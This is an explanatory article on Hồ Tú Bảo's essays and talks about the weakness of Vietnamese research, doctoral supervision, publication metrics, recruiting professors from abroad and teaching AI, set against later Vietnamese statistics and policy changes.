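# Hồ Tú Bảo on building AI research capacity and talent in Vietnam

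## Who Hồ Tú Bảo is and what he thinks is wrong with Vietnamese research

Hồ Tú Bảo is a Vietnamese computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve with experience. He worked in Japan from 1993 to 2018 and now runs a data science laboratory in Hanoi. Besides technical papers, he has written and lectured, often in Vietnamese, on why Vietnam produced so little research of international standing and how it could produce more. His proposals cover how to train researchers, find professors, draw on Vietnamese scientists who live abroad, and fund and judge research.

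Hồ was a second-year mathematics student in Hanoi when he joined the army in 1971, and he served as a scout at Quảng Trị the following year, according to a newspaper profile, Tri thức và Cuộc sống's *GS.TSKH Hồ Tú Bảo* (2026). After the war he took a degree in applied mathematics at Hanoi University of Technology (1978) and joined the Institute of Information Technology, a state research institute in Hanoi. He did his doctoral research at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, and received his doctorate from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris in 1987. Professor Phan Đình Diệu had suggested in 1984 that he take up AI. According to *Tu-Bao Ho*, his career page at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), he was an associate professor at the Hanoi institute in 1991 and a visiting fellow at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1992. In 1993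 he took a post at JAIST, a national graduate university, where he became a full professor in 1998. Since 2018 he has directed the Data Science Lab of the Vietnam Institute for Advanced Study in Mathematics (VIASM) in Hanoi and served as scientific director of the John von Neumann Institute, part of Vietnam National University, Ho Chi Minh City.

In *Nghĩ về nghiên cứu và giáo dục ở Việt Nam* ("Thoughts on research and education in Vietnam"), an essay he wrote in 2007 for a book marking the eightieth birthday of the mathematician Hoàng Tụy, Hồ recalls that while he was abroad he kept teaching, running seminars and supervising graduate students in Vietnam, and took part in state research projects there. He therefore knows both systems from the inside, which few of their critics do. But his comparison is uneven, because he admits that the foreign institutions he knows best are strong research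 centres and that the field he knows in Vietnam is computing. He extends his judgement to other sciences only "to some extent".

His views are scattered across essays, talk slides, and articles in newspapers and in Tia Sáng, a Vietnamese magazine on science, education and society. These are opinion pieces. Their statistics are mostly other people's, and the slides often give claims without the arguments for them. Most of the early pieces are about science in general or information and communication technology (ICT), with AI listed as one ICT field alongside others such as networking, software engineering and information security.

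### The figures in the 2007 talk

Hồ gave a talk on ICT education and research, *Một số vấn đề về giáo dục và nghiên cứu công nghệ*, at ICT Hanoi 2007. In his slides, he started by describing a fast-growing country whose universities were not keeping up. Internet users had risen from 0.2% of the population in 2000 to 20.3% in 2007. But only 10% of Vietnamese aged 20 to 24 were in higher education in 2004, against 41% in Thailand, according to the World Bank. Vietnam had to enrol far more students while already short of teachers. The General Statistics Office counted 1.666 million students and 53,000 teachers in 2006, or 31 students per teacher.

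Hồ did not blame this on low spending. Under a heading about the low efficiency of investment in education, he showed that Vietnam spent 4.3% of its GDP on education in 2004, slightly more than South Korea or Thailand and well above China's 2.5%. This is weak evidence of inefficiency, because a similar share of a much smaller income per head buys much less per student. The figure is consistent with poverty as well as waste.

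Hồ reproduced a count of university publications for 2006 that American professors had presented at a forum with President Nguyễn Minh Triết in June 2007. Vietnam National University, Hanoi and Hanoi University of Technology each had 34 publications, while Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok had 743 and Seoul National University had 4,556.

For figures over a longer period, Hồ relied on the physicist Phạm Duy Hiển, who had counted 798 papers "made in Vietnam" in international journals between 1995 and 2004. More than half were in mathematics (300) and theoretical physics (131), which need little equipment. ICT had 38, fewer than four a year. Journal counts understate computing research because computer scientists publish much of their best work at selective conferences, as Hồ explains in an appendix to the essay. But he guessed that Vietnamese papers were about as rare at well-ranked conferences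 as in good journals.

### Thailand and Vietnam, 2001–02

Hồ also showed Phạm's comparison with Thailand. It is more informative than the totals alone because it separates papers with foreign co-authors from those without.

| International journal papers, 2001–02 | Thailand | Vietnam | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3,103 | 737 | 4 to 1 |
| With foreign co-authors | 1,739 | 546 | 3 to 1 |
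| Citations to those by December 2006 | 13,912 | 4,681 | 3 to 1 |
| Without foreign co-authors | 1,364 | 173 | 8 to 1 |
| Citations to those by December 2006 | 5,324 | 323 | 16 to 1 |
| Made by universities | 1,208 | 69 | 17 to 1 |
| In mathematics and physics | 68 | 104 | 0.7 to 1 |

(The two Vietnamese subtotals, 546 and 173, fall 18 short of 737. Probably two digits changed places and 546 should be 564; nothing below depends on it.)

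Thailand published four times as many papers as Vietnam overall. Among papers with no foreign co-author, its lead was eight to one, because 44% of Thai papers were of this kind and only 23% of Vietnamese ones. The second ratio is the better guide to what Vietnam could do on its own, because people inside the country had to find the question, do the work with the money and equipment they had, and write it up well enough for an international journal to accept it. With a joint paper, the foreign partner may have supplied the problem, the laboratory or the supervision.

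The citation counts fit this reading. Papers with foreign co-authors averaged roughly eight citations in both countries, while papers without them averaged 3.9 in Thailand and 1.9 in Vietnam. Because Vietnamese papers lagged only when they had no foreign authors, the gap suggests a problem with working conditions at home more than with the people. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Vietnam's output leaned towards mathematics, where papers gather few citations in any country. Foreign co-authorship isn't in itself a sign of weakness either, since more than half of the Thai papers had foreign authors too.

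The university figures are the worst. Chulalongkorn published 302 papers in those two years, while the national universities in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City published 33 between them. Of those 33, 28 were in mathematics and physics. In all other subjects combined, the two Vietnamese universities published five papers and Chulalongkorn published 287.

### Why he thought research was weak

From this material Hồ concluded that the quality of education in Vietnam falls as the level of study rises, with graduate education furthest from international standards. This is only an experienced teacher's judgement, because he had no measurements for each level and publication counts reflect only the highest. The closest thing to an argument for it is in the essay, where he contrasts national pride in schoolchildren's olympiad medals with the small number of adult scientists who attempt hard problems. Otherwise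 his case rests on how universities ran their graduate programmes. He wanted less classroom teaching for master's students and firmer publication requirements for doctoral students.

The slides mostly list symptoms. *Nghĩ về nghiên cứu và giáo dục ở Việt Nam* discusses causes, and the first is the lack of anywhere to do research. He wrote that Vietnam's universities were all teaching universities, while universities in other countries are a major source of research. Lecturers had too many classes. Many had done research only during their doctorates, and better equipment alone would not have helped them because they didn't have enough experience to know what to work on. Money was also short, and the state had set up national key laboratories without the supporting arrangements that would let people work in them full time.

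Research institutes were not much better in his account. A large share of their staff did work unrelated to research, nobody required them to produce results, and those who did gained little from it. Partly because salaries did not cover the cost of living, many groups lived on routine applications of known methods, which he thought was a job for companies. He summed this up as the state supporting many scientists who did no science.

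The second cause was a shortage of leading scientists. Hồ defines a leading scientist as someone who knows the field deeply, still does research, follows work elsewhere, publishes in ranked outlets and can organise a group. Vietnam had few such people because many of its best scientists had short "scientific lifespans", either because they lacked a place to work or because they moved early into management. Building a reputation usually takes decades of steady research. Hồ's example of a long scientific career was Hoàng Tụy, whose seminar he had attended as a student in the 1970s.

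In the talk he described this shortage by age group. The people who ran Vietnamese ICT were over 50. They had served it through hard years, had concentrated on teaching and had had few chances to work with foreigners. Below them he saw a missing generation aged 40 to 50, few of whom had gone into teaching and research. The group under 40 was better trained, and many of them had returned from study abroad. In the essay he attributes the gap to the upheaval that followed the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and to "other reasons" he does not name. The dates fit, since somebody aged 40 to 50 in 2007 was between 22 and 32 in 1989, about the age for a doctorate or a first post. But he gave no head count by age, and a gap of this kind is easy to overstate from inside a small field. He advised giving the under-40s an environment to grow in, and he also had a plan for recruiting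 professors from abroad.

Incentives made all of this worse. Some international journals and conferences are far harder to get into than others, but Vietnam's points system for the title of professor largely ignored the difference. Scientists who wanted the title therefore had reason to publish many papers in easy venues, and their doctoral students learned to do the same.

Last, nobody set a direction for research. Vietnamese who trained abroad had not always chosen their own topics, so they came home with scattered specialties and had no leaders to bring them together. Hồ accepted the common saying that without basic research (the search for new knowledge) there can be no applied research (the search for knowledge that solves a practical problem). But he thought the saying was also used to excuse basic research that nobody had chosen carefully and that led to nothing. In his view, a poor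 country should have most of its scientists work on practical national problems and keep basic research for those who could produce results.

His numbers in the essay are rougher than those in the talk. He divided Phạm's estimate of 2,400 international papers in ten years, about 800 of them produced entirely in Vietnam, by some 5,300 professors and associate professors. That came to about half a paper each over the decade, or a sixth of a paper counting only the work done entirely in Vietnam. He also guessed that computing research done in Vietnam had produced no more than one paper a year in reputable international journals, though he said he had not compiled statistics. Phạm's figure of 38 ICT papers in ten years is nearly four a year, so either Hồ's guess was too low or he would not have considered most of those journals reputable. Both figures are small enough to support his point.

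### How much of this is still true

Vietnam now publishes far more research than it did two decades ago. Vietnam National University, Hanoi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists more than 2,400 papers for 2025 in Web of Science and Scopus, the two main international indexes of journals, compared with 34 in the 2006 count. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of paper, but a difference in method can't explain a seventyfold gap. VietNamNet reported a national total of 14,880 Web of Science papers in 2025, up 18.63% on the year before and about 0.53% of the world total. Phạm's estimate for 1995–2004 works out at 240 a year.

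The two big national research institutes contributed under 10% of the 2025 papers, and nearly all the rest came from universities. The statement that Vietnam has only teaching universities is therefore out of date. It still fairly describes many of them, since only 72 of the 264 universities reached 40 indexed papers that year.

Incentives have also shifted towards international publication. Vietnam National University, Hanoi pays towards papers in indexed journals and gives priority to those in the upper half of their field. In *Quản lý công bố khoa học và công nghệ Việt Nam*, Trần, Kiều and Trần (2024), who work at the Ministry of Science and Technology, attribute part of the national rise to rules that require international papers from candidates for professor and from many state-funded projects. They also report persistent problems with domestic journals. Over 400 publish papers that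 count towards a professor's title, but only 15 of these journals were in Scopus or Web of Science by September 2024, and some did not use independent reviewers. Hồ made much the same complaint about most domestic journals in 2007. Paying for each indexed paper can also repeat the fault he saw in the old points system, by encouraging researchers to chase numbers in foreign journals instead of Vietnamese ones.

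None of these totals separates papers with foreign co-authors from papers without. Vietnam did badly on that test in 2001–02, and until somebody repeats it, the growth in output does not show how much of the research capacity is Vietnam's own.

The pattern in AI is similar. Ngo (2025), in *Vietnam set to become a regional AI powerhouse*, reports UNESCO's assessment that Vietnamese AI papers rose from 134 in 2010 to about 520 a year in 2017–18 and more than 4,000 in 2023, with Vietnam 26th in the world in 2022. UNESCO still named research quality as a main challenge. In the interview *GS.TS Nguyễn Thanh Thủy* (2019), a veteran of the field said that Vietnam had almost no papers at the leading AI conferences, the computing venues Hồ cares about most. He put the number of people with doctorates in AI and related areas at around 200. Ngo gives about 300 AI PhDs and postdoctoral researchers for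 2025. The two categories differ, but the number of papers has clearly grown much faster than the number of specialists. Three hundred people could not plausibly write 4,000 papers a year, so many must come from researchers in other fields who use AI, or from joint work with foreign groups.

The gap left by the missing generation is mostly no longer a problem, because its members would now be between 59 and 69, and the returnees Hồ placed his hopes in are old enough to run departments. Today, senior AI people of any age are scarce. VNU-ITI's *For the first time the 2025 annual report on artificial intelligence*, which draws on a survey of 127 research institutes and universities as well as companies and public bodies, found highly skilled staff and computing power still unevenly spread across regions and organisations.

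## How he would train researchers and judge their work

Hồ bases his proposals on training on the difference between learning and research. He defines learning as taking in existing knowledge and research as finding new knowledge that matters. In *Nghĩ về nghiên cứu và giáo dục ở Việt Nam* he argues that a master's degree is for learning and a doctorate is for research, but that Vietnamese universities often expected master's students to defend something new while their doctoral students produced little that was new.

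### The two degrees

A master's student should finish with a thorough knowledge of one specialty. AI is mentioned only as an example of a specialty within computing, alongside computer networks and software engineering. Master's programmes abroad usually last two years. Students take about ten courses, mostly in the first year, and choose a specialty and a supervisor within a few months. In the second year they work through a standard book on their specialty, take part in a laboratory's work and carry out a project. The project is the first part of a longer piece of research for the few who go on to a doctorate, and gives the rest practice in solving real problems.

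Vietnamese programmes typically had about 20 courses, largely the same for every student, which took up most of the time. Hồ blames a shortage of laboratories and supervisors, and the lack of any place where teachers and students could work together every day. He also suspects that some administrators had no model to follow, because the old Eastern European system had no master's degree. Most of the master's students he met dreaded being asked at their defence what was new in their thesis, which by his definition is a question for doctoral students.

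He thought students needed textbooks as well as fewer courses. Lecturers often taught from a book that their students did not own, and few students could follow slides downloaded from foreign universities without a textbook. His version of the degree would probably cost more per student than the one it replaced, though he gave no estimate, because supervised laboratory work takes more staff time than large lectures.

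A doctoral graduate should be able to find a question worth answering, answer it, and write up and present the result to researchers abroad. Hồ thought that very many Vietnamese theses only applied known methods. As evidence, he showed the audience at ICT Hanoi 2007 five thesis titles that Tia Sáng had printed, including a study of students' demand for films. This is thin evidence, since a dull title can belong to a good thesis and none of the five was in computing.

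### Who could supervise 20,000 doctorates

The government planned to train 20,000 new doctorate holders by 2020, about half of them in Vietnam, mainly to staff the universities. An education ministry official told the Hanoi Times, in *Vietnam strives to improve quality of higher education* (2014), that only 10% of university and college lecturers had finished a doctorate. Hồ argued that quality should come before quantity. He wanted universities to select doctoral students and supervisors carefully and to enforce the graduation requirements strictly. He wrote that Vietnam could not train so many people quickly, cheaply and well, even with political determination.

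His best argument was that professors averaged half an international paper each per decade, or a sixth of a paper for work done entirely in Vietnam. If each paper had one professor among its authors, at most 46% of professors could have published internationally in the decade, and at most 15% could have done so with work done entirely in Vietnam. The true shares were probably lower because active researchers publish repeatedly, although papers co-written by several professors would raise them. Hồ thought that a supervisor who had never published in an international journal could hardly guide a student to do it. By that standard, most of the country's professors were not qualified to supervise. In ICT, which had 38 home-produced journal papers in ten years, only a few dozen professors may have been qualified.

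In early 2007 the education ministry was considering requiring every doctoral candidate to publish one paper in a foreign journal or conference proceedings and another in a reputable domestic journal. Universities were admitting 1,000 to 1,400 doctoral students a year. If each had to publish a paper in an international journal, they would need four to six times as many papers as the whole country was publishing. Hồ said there was no way to do this.

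The domestic half of the government's plan comes to about 1,000 doctorates a year, no more than universities were already admitting, so the main difficulty was the higher standard students would now have to meet. Vietnam could not maintain both the number and the standard, and Hồ chose the standard. He wanted universities to appoint supervisors based on their current research and their record with earlier students, regardless of degrees or administrative rank. He pointed to China, where not every professor may supervise doctoral students. If universities had applied this rule faithfully, doctoral training in Vietnam would have shrunk for years while they badly needed lecturers. Hồ wanted to fill part of the gap by recruiting professors from abroad.

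### Publication as the test

In May 2007 Tia Sáng published an article on a draft policy that would make international publication the most important criterion for judging basic research. Hồ agreed with it in a comment, *Góp ý sau khi đọc bài “Đánh giá nghiên cứu cơ bản”*. He argued that basic research should add to the world's knowledge, so specialists from around the world should judge it. But he added that each field has its own "culture" of publishing, a phrase he took from the computer scientist Ngô Quang Hưng.

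In mathematics or physics, people usually submit a page or two to a conference and nearly everybody gets in, so a conference paper counts for little. Computer scientists submit a full paper, which three or four specialists review over about two months. Conferences typically accept around a quarter of submissions, and many of the best accept only 10–15%. The top-ranked conferences Hồ named were all in AI, including NIPS (now NeurIPS), ICML and IJCAI. He reported that the University of Washington counted a paper at the AI conference AAAI as equal to one in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* when it hired professors. Ngô gave speed as one reason for the custom. A journal could take one or two years to accept a paper, by which time the result was out of date, while a conference took about six months.

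An assessor who counts only journal articles gives AI researchers a reason to publish their best work in journals, which are slower than conferences. Hồ also warned against using acceptance rates as a shortcut for judging conferences, since one that attracts only strong submissions can accept a larger share of them and still be very hard to get into.

His own amendment to the draft doctoral rule isn't fully consistent with this. He wanted to change "journal or conference" to "journal and conference" because some "international" conferences accepted anyone who paid the fee. Under that wording, a student with a paper at ICML but no journal article could not graduate. His other suggestion, that specialists in each field should decide which conferences count, would exclude the bad conferences without blocking such a student.

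Hồ also thought students needed to attend good conferences. A trip abroad cost about $2,000, and he wanted every doctoral student to have at least one paid for. He saw that if funders paid only for people with accepted papers, the money would go on trips to mediocre conferences, because the top ones rarely accepted Vietnamese papers. He thought people learned more by attending a major conference without a paper than by presenting at a mediocre one. Bringing conferences to Vietnam was cheaper. When IJCAI met in Hyderabad in 2007, 280 people from India took part, compared with five when it met in Edinburgh two years earlier. Hồ helped organise several AI and data-mining conferences in Vietnam, but he was disappointed by how few local lecturers and students came.

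### Does this reward quantity?

People who are paid or promoted by the number of their papers will write more papers, even when they have no more to say. Hồ had made this complaint about the points system for professors, and he proposed counting only papers in recognised outlets. He recommended following most Chinese universities, which at the time required at least two papers in indexed journals or conferences for a doctorate in science or engineering. A fixed requirement would also make it harder for examiners to pass a weak thesis out of politeness.

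I think the objection is weaker against a graduation requirement than against bonuses or points, because a student who has met the requirement gains nothing from a third paper.

But students still have a reason to look for the easiest outlet that counts. Hồ raised this problem in slides from 2010 or later, saying he suspected that many papers funded by NAFOSTED, the state research fund, were in journals at the bottom of the expanded Science Citation Index. That index covered 8,207 journals, compared with 3,773 in the core version.

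The article that accompanies those slides, *Đánh giá định lượng kết quả nghiên cứu khoa học*, explains three measures meant to capture quality as well as quantity.

A paper's citation count, the number of times other publications refer to it, can be compared only within a field, because papers in the life sciences averaged about six citations, those in physics and chemistry three, and those in mathematics and computing one. The count also depends on the database. One quantum computing textbook had about 2,800 citations in Web of Science and 4,300 in Google Scholar. Totals for a person are even less reliable, especially for Vietnamese authors, because different names become identical when a database drops the accents. In Hồ's invented example, a search for "Nguyen Anh Tuan" returns 100 cited papers, but only 60 are by the right man, and the search misses 20 of his other papers.

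The impact factor measures a journal. The 2009 figure is the number of citations made that year to the journal's papers from 2007 and 2008, divided by the number of those papers. If 100 papers drew 250 citations, the impact factor is 2.5. It is a poor measure of any one paper, since the most cited 15% of papers receive half the citations. Averages also differ by field, with 4.763 in molecular and cell biology and 0.631 in computing.

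A researcher's H-index is the largest number N such that they have N papers with at least N citations each. Somebody with nine papers cited more than ten times, five cited exactly ten times and 26 cited less often has an H-index of 10. The index ignores how much each author contributed, counts hostile citations in a researcher's favor and undervalues people with a few very important papers. Ngô Bảo Châu, who won the Fields Medal, had an H-index of 6.

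Hồ concluded that assessors should combine several measures, compare people only within their field and consult experts where needed. He also asked whether such measures could replace part of the points system for professors. They would separate strong work from weak better than a plain count does, but the Ngô Bảo Châu example shows why nobody should apply them mechanically.

### How the rules have changed

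Vietnam moved towards Hồ's position in 2017 and partly away from it in 2021. The education ministry's 2017 regulation required doctoral candidates to publish either two papers, one of them in a Web of Science or Scopus journal, or two papers in peer-reviewed foreign journals or international conference proceedings. Its 2021 regulation let candidates qualify with papers in well-rated Vietnamese journals alone. Whether that lowered the standard depends on the journals, and very few of the Vietnamese journals that count towards a professor's title are in the international indexes.

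In 2007 Hồ proposed that each field have one national journal of confirmed quality. A draft circular, *Thông tư quy định quản lý bài báo khoa học* (2025), would take a step in that direction by setting up a system for assessing and ranking Vietnamese journals. *Đổi mới đánh giá nghiên cứu* (2026), a review by the science ministry's information and statistics department, recommends judging researchers on a profile of contributions that can include data, software and policy advice, with more weight on integrity. It keeps paper and citation counts as one kind of evidence alongside expert judgement, much as Hồ did. The department suggests trying these changes first at a few institutions.

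The supervision calculation also gives a different result now. In *AI và Con người* ("AI and people"), a 2025 talk at Hanoi University of Science and Technology, Hồ said that Vietnam had 743 professors and 5,629 associate professors in August 2024, only about a fifth more than in 2004. The 14,880 Web of Science papers reported for 2025 amount to 2.3 per professor that year, counting both ranks, compared with about one per professor every 20 years before. This overstates the improvement, because many of the papers have foreign co-authors or no professor among their authors. Even so, a shortage of professors who have ever published abroad can no longer be the general problem it was in 2007, though it may persist in particular fields and universities.

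### From training researchers to teaching everyone AI

In 2007 Hồ listed AI among the essential fields of ICT in which Vietnamese researchers should aim to publish internationally. The first of his articles covered here that is mainly about AI is *AI nào cho Việt Nam?* ("Which AI for Vietnam?"), probably from 2018, judging by the events it mentions. In it he argued that Vietnam should prioritise AI that analyses data over robots and self-driving cars. His examples were finding relevant documents in government archives, forecasting supply and demand for crops, spotting irregular public spending as it happens, and helping small firms plan.

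His emphasis on data came from experience. More than thirty years earlier, Vietnamese researchers had tried to build an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists, to diagnose illness in remote clinics. It failed, as such systems did elsewhere, because doctors could not put most of what they knew into explicit rules. Machine learning avoids this problem by finding patterns in records of what doctors did. Vietnam therefore needed databases and people who could analyse them. However, the article's only point about training is that the country needs an elite AI workforce linked with experts abroad.

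He went into more detail in *Dạy AI* ("Teaching AI"), a 2024 talk at VIASM on why and how AI teaching should change. He counted 308 universities, of which at least 108 taught information technology, and wrote "~160?" beside the 108. He divided the workforce into about 6% who make AI and 94% who use it, and proposed different teaching for each group. The split comes from a PwC analysis of job data from January 2017, long before ChatGPT, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

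Hồ described four kinds of undergraduate teaching:

- a full degree in AI
- basic AI for students of information technology
- an introduction to AI for students of other subjects
- a degree in business analytics for students of economics and business

His model curriculum for AI training starts with linear algebra, optimisation, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics. It then adds programming and databases, machine learning, language processing or computer vision, large-scale computing, and courses on ethics and data privacy. He has emphasised foundations since 2007, when companies complained that they had to retrain ICT graduates for three to six months. Hồ replied that universities should teach the basics and how to learn independently, rather than chase employers' changing demands.

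Ngô Xuân Bách of the technology company FPT spoke at the same session. In *AI từ góc nhìn học thuật tới công nghiệp*, he pointed out that universities judge an AI model mainly by its accuracy in experiments, while companies also need it to be fast, reliable, secure and easy to maintain. Hồ's curriculum includes an applied project, but a student could complete most of it without meeting those demands.

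By 2025 his audience included people with no technical background. Hồ told listeners at VIASM to learn what AI can and cannot do, and to use it to extend their abilities without coming to depend on it. In October he spoke to more than 500 management students and, according to FSB's *Over 500 Executives Join Professor Hồ Tú Bảo* (2025), told them that value now lies more in asking good questions than in having answers. The advice is sensible but too general to build a course on.

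His measure of success also shifted. In 2007 he calculated papers per professor. In the 2025 talk at Hanoi University of Science and Technology, he asked how many of the country's professors and doctorate holders had any connection with production, and compared Vietnam's 315 patents in 2023 with South Korea's 134,734. This was a change of emphasis, since in 2007 he had also shown patent figures and already wanted most scientists to do applied work.

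Policy has also moved toward teaching AI to everyone. Vietnam National University, Hanoi designed an online introduction to digital technology and AI for all its regular students from the 2025 intake, Giáo dục Việt Nam reported in *Đưa AI trở thành môn bắt buộc*. In May 2025, the Communist Party's general secretary, Tô Lâm, asked in which grade schools should start teaching AI, and said that pupils in grades 9 and 10 should already be learning it. In the same article, Professor Nguyễn Đình Đức warned that compulsory AI courses would need retrained lecturers, computing power and teaching materials.

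Lecturers may be the hardest of these to find. One 2025 estimate puts the number of AI PhDs and postdoctoral researchers in Vietnam at about 300, or roughly one for each university, and some of them work in companies. A few teachers can introduce many students to AI through an online course, but the laboratory work and individual supervision that Hồ wanted for master's and doctoral students require more teachers per student. In his recent talks on AI, he does not say who would provide this training.

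## Where the professors should come from

Hồ wanted Vietnam to build a new university that could train researchers to an international standard, and he thought the hardest part would be finding the professors. He made this case in *Về đội ngũ giáo sư của đại học chất lượng cao* ("On the professors of a high-quality university"), an article in the newspaper Tiền Phong. The article is about universities in general and does not mention AI.

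### A "high-quality" university

People also called the planned university "leading" and "world-class". Hồ objected that Vietnam already had leading universities, and that they were far behind middling ones elsewhere. If "leading" meant matching the leading universities of developed countries, he thought Vietnam was at least fifty years away. "World-class" had no clear definition, and people in Vietnam often took the word "international" as a guarantee of quality. He preferred "high-quality" because people in many countries understand it in roughly the same way, although it isn't a measurement either.

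His more modest target for the next ten to twenty years was for the university to match the leading ones in the region, or fairly good ones in scientifically advanced countries. After that, some of its fields might reach a high international level.

He named four conditions: sound policy and management, able professors on a living wage, able students with scholarships for the poor, and good facilities. Students would be easy to find, because ability among school leavers varies little from year to year. Facilities would not be hard to provide either. Somebody had calculated that Vietnam could build the university by buying one fewer Boeing, and Hồ replied that slightly less waste or corruption would cover the cost. Policy depended on the government and a few outstanding managers. The rest of his article is about the professors.

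Vietnam could not solve this problem by importing a famous university's curriculum. In Hồ's view, good lecturers have to be active researchers whose results specialists abroad recognise. Becoming one takes years of work in good universities, which Vietnam did not have. The Boeing comparison also leaves out salaries, which the state must pay every year. Hồ did not estimate the cost of attracting a professor from a post abroad.

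### Three sources of professors

Hồ and some of his colleagues proposed recruiting from three groups:

- leading professors at universities and research institutes in Vietnam
- overseas Vietnamese scientists, including well-known ones who had retired
- outstanding young Vietnamese who had just finished their studies abroad

The new graduates would start as assistant professors, and many would eventually succeed the two older groups. A professor who returns at 55 and retires at 65 has only ten years to prepare a successor. One South Korean professor whose record Hồ later reviewed went from doctorate to full professor in ten years, but he spent most of that time at KAIST, a university with generous state funding.

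Hồ did not expect many good foreign professors to come, and he doubted that foreign partners would look after the project as their own for long. He therefore relied most on overseas Vietnamese. Many of the best were between 50 and retirement age. He described them as almost the last Vietnamese scientists abroad who spoke Vietnamese well, felt closely tied to the country and might return, so he thought Vietnam had to act before it lost the chance to recruit them.

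He was right that this group would not be available for long, since its members are now retired or close to it. But young people who grew up in Vietnam kept moving abroad, including the students Hồ was teaching in Japan. AVSE Global, an association of Vietnamese experts abroad founded in 2011, has more than 10,000 members. Hiroshima University's *Science, technology, and education are key in the era of digital transformation* describes a 2025 conference held by a network of Vietnamese academics in Japan, with sessions on subjects from economics to robotics. Vietnam had good reason to hurry because it risked losing one group's decades of experience, but it could still have recruited from abroad if it had missed that chance.

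### Why people lose form at home

The difficulty with the first group is that, according to Hồ, most of Vietnam's once-excellent teachers, many of them trained abroad, had lost their "form" after years in poor working conditions. The same could happen to anyone he recruited from the other two groups, so the plan works only if the new university offers better conditions.

He described those conditions in *Từ tinh thần đổi mới Võ Văn Kiệt nghĩ về khoa học*, which he wrote in 2009 for the first anniversary of Võ Văn Kiệt's death. The former prime minister, a reformer, had feared that Vietnam would fall behind other countries. Hồ was concerned that few scientists in Vietnam managed to keep doing productive research and that the state organised and funded research poorly.

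His first proposal was to create good working environments for strong research groups. Researchers need adequate facilities, enough pay and funding to concentrate on their work, and policies that give them a reason to do it well. Vietnam had spent mainly on facilities, setting up 17 national key laboratories and buying expensive machines, some of which sat unused under covers. Meanwhile, most scientists took second jobs to make a living. Hồ wanted the state to select the best people in fields the country urgently needed and pay them allowances worth several times their salaries. In return, they would form groups of established scientists and outstanding young ones and commit to specific tasks.

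His second proposal concerned how the state chose projects. He wanted independent funds to award money based on the quality of a proposal and the applicant's past results. He also thought officials sometimes set research questions far too narrowly. Of 25 national projects announced for 2010, only two were in medicine and pharmacy, and one of these was to design an electric operating table, for which officials had specified even the angles of rotation. Hồ would have asked for medical equipment to replace imports, so that many groups could compete with different devices.

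He set out a procedure for choosing projects. A council picks a field, and a respected scientist drafts the goals and requirements. Research groups then submit proposals, specialists review them, and the winners sign contracts with the state and face an evaluation at the end. The state would publish all of this online. Openness matters especially to people returning from abroad. Hồ reported that managers at one large university in Hanoi had tipped off scientists close to them and that the selection of proposals took exactly one day. A newcomer without friends in the administration would not have heard about it in time.

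Hồ said he was offering solutions, not trying to prove the diagnosis. The best evidence for the diagnosis is still the comparison with Thailand, in which Vietnamese papers were cited less than Thai ones only when they had no foreign co-authors.

### Lessons from four Asian universities

In *Từ mấy đại học quanh ta nghĩ về khoa học*, published in Tia Sáng in May 2009, Hồ supported the argument with examples from his own contacts. The article is about science policy in general, but the researchers it describes all work in computing, and one is an AI specialist.

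At Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, he noticed that lecturers had offices and places to eat, so they could work on campus all day. He thought it also helped that Thai lecturers had often studied abroad for years (six to eight, for most of a group he met from another Thai university) and earned enough to concentrate on teaching and research. He also pointed to ancestry, saying that most were of Chinese descent and therefore as able as academics anywhere in Asia. He gave no evidence for this, and ancestry is a poor explanation of research output. His argument doesn't need the claim anyway, since he thought Vietnamese researchers had started out just as able.

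Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and KAIST both changed their rules to reward people who kept doing research long after their doctorates. Nanyang had required associate professors to leave at 58, while full professors could stay until 65. It began letting outstanding associate professors stay until 65 too, and asked Hồ to assess two of them. One had written 99 journal papers over about 20 years. The other, who had held a doctorate for about 11 years, had 32 journal papers and 115 conference papers. KAIST normally made full professors wait seven years for tenure, but had begun letting them apply earlier. The candidate Hồ reviewed there had 37 papers in indexed journals and had won 30 research grants.

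These were candidates for advancement at two of Asia's best universities, so they were probably stronger than the average lecturer. Hồ said, based on staff web pages, that the two in Singapore were not exceptions. The examples also don't show the separate effects of training, pay and facilities, because these universities had all three.

His Chinese example was Zhi-Hua Zhou, an AI researcher who earned all his degrees at Nanjing University and became a full professor there at 29. In 2007 Zhou became a Cheung Kong Scholar, under a programme that the Chinese education ministry had started with a Hong Kong company in 1998. The programme paid scholars about ten times an ordinary professor's salary. By 2008 it had appointed 905 professors, 259 of whom had been abroad or had recently returned, and 403 lecturers, all from Hong Kong or abroad. About half of the awards went to people already working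 in mainland China. Professors could either work in China for at least nine months a year or keep a post elsewhere and come for as little as two months.

Zhou's career suggests that a country can produce a leading scientist at home if it gives talented young people good conditions and promotes them quickly. This fits Hồ's argument about working conditions better than his emphasis on overseas recruits. Hồ's plan for Vietnam was to fund about 100 excellent people to build 100 strong groups, without requiring that they come from abroad.

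South Korea had used new institutions to bring people home. In the 1960s it founded the research institute KIST and recruited scientists from abroad, some of whom later moved to Korean companies and universities. 이 and 정 describe this in *해외과학자 유치요인에 관한 컨조인트 분석*, a study of how to attract overseas scientists to an institute like KIST in Vietnam. Hồ hoped a high-quality university would do something close to what KIST did.

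### Vietnamese students at JAIST

Hồ's work in Japan shows what a scientist can do for Vietnam without moving back. In his slides *Nhìn lại 13 năm ở JAIST* ("Looking back on 13 years at JAIST"), Hồ wrote that JAIST had only six Vietnamese between 1993 and 1999, including himself and other staff, and did not cooperate with Vietnamese universities. In March 2000, JAIST signed an agreement with the Vietnamese Academy of Science and Technology and Hanoi University of Science. By the end of 2006, 25 Vietnamese had earned doctorates at JAIST and 10 had earned master's degrees. Another 29 were studying there, more than from any other foreign country except China.

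Twenty-five doctorates is a large number compared with the few dozen ICT professors in Vietnam who may have been qualified to supervise, though it is small compared with the government's target of 20,000. Some of the JAIST doctorates, however, were in fields other than ICT.

Nobody seems to have published how many graduates went home. Even the total is uncertain. "First International Workshop on JAIST Alumni Day" (2024) gives more than 300, while the Vietnam branch's president gave about 200 in a greeting that JAIST (2024) published. Sixty-two alumni attended the workshop in Hanoi.

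Individual careers took several directions:

- Nguyen Tri Thanh finished his doctorate in 2008 and teaches at the University of Engineering and Technology in Hanoi, according to VNU-UET's *Tri-Thanh NGUYEN*.
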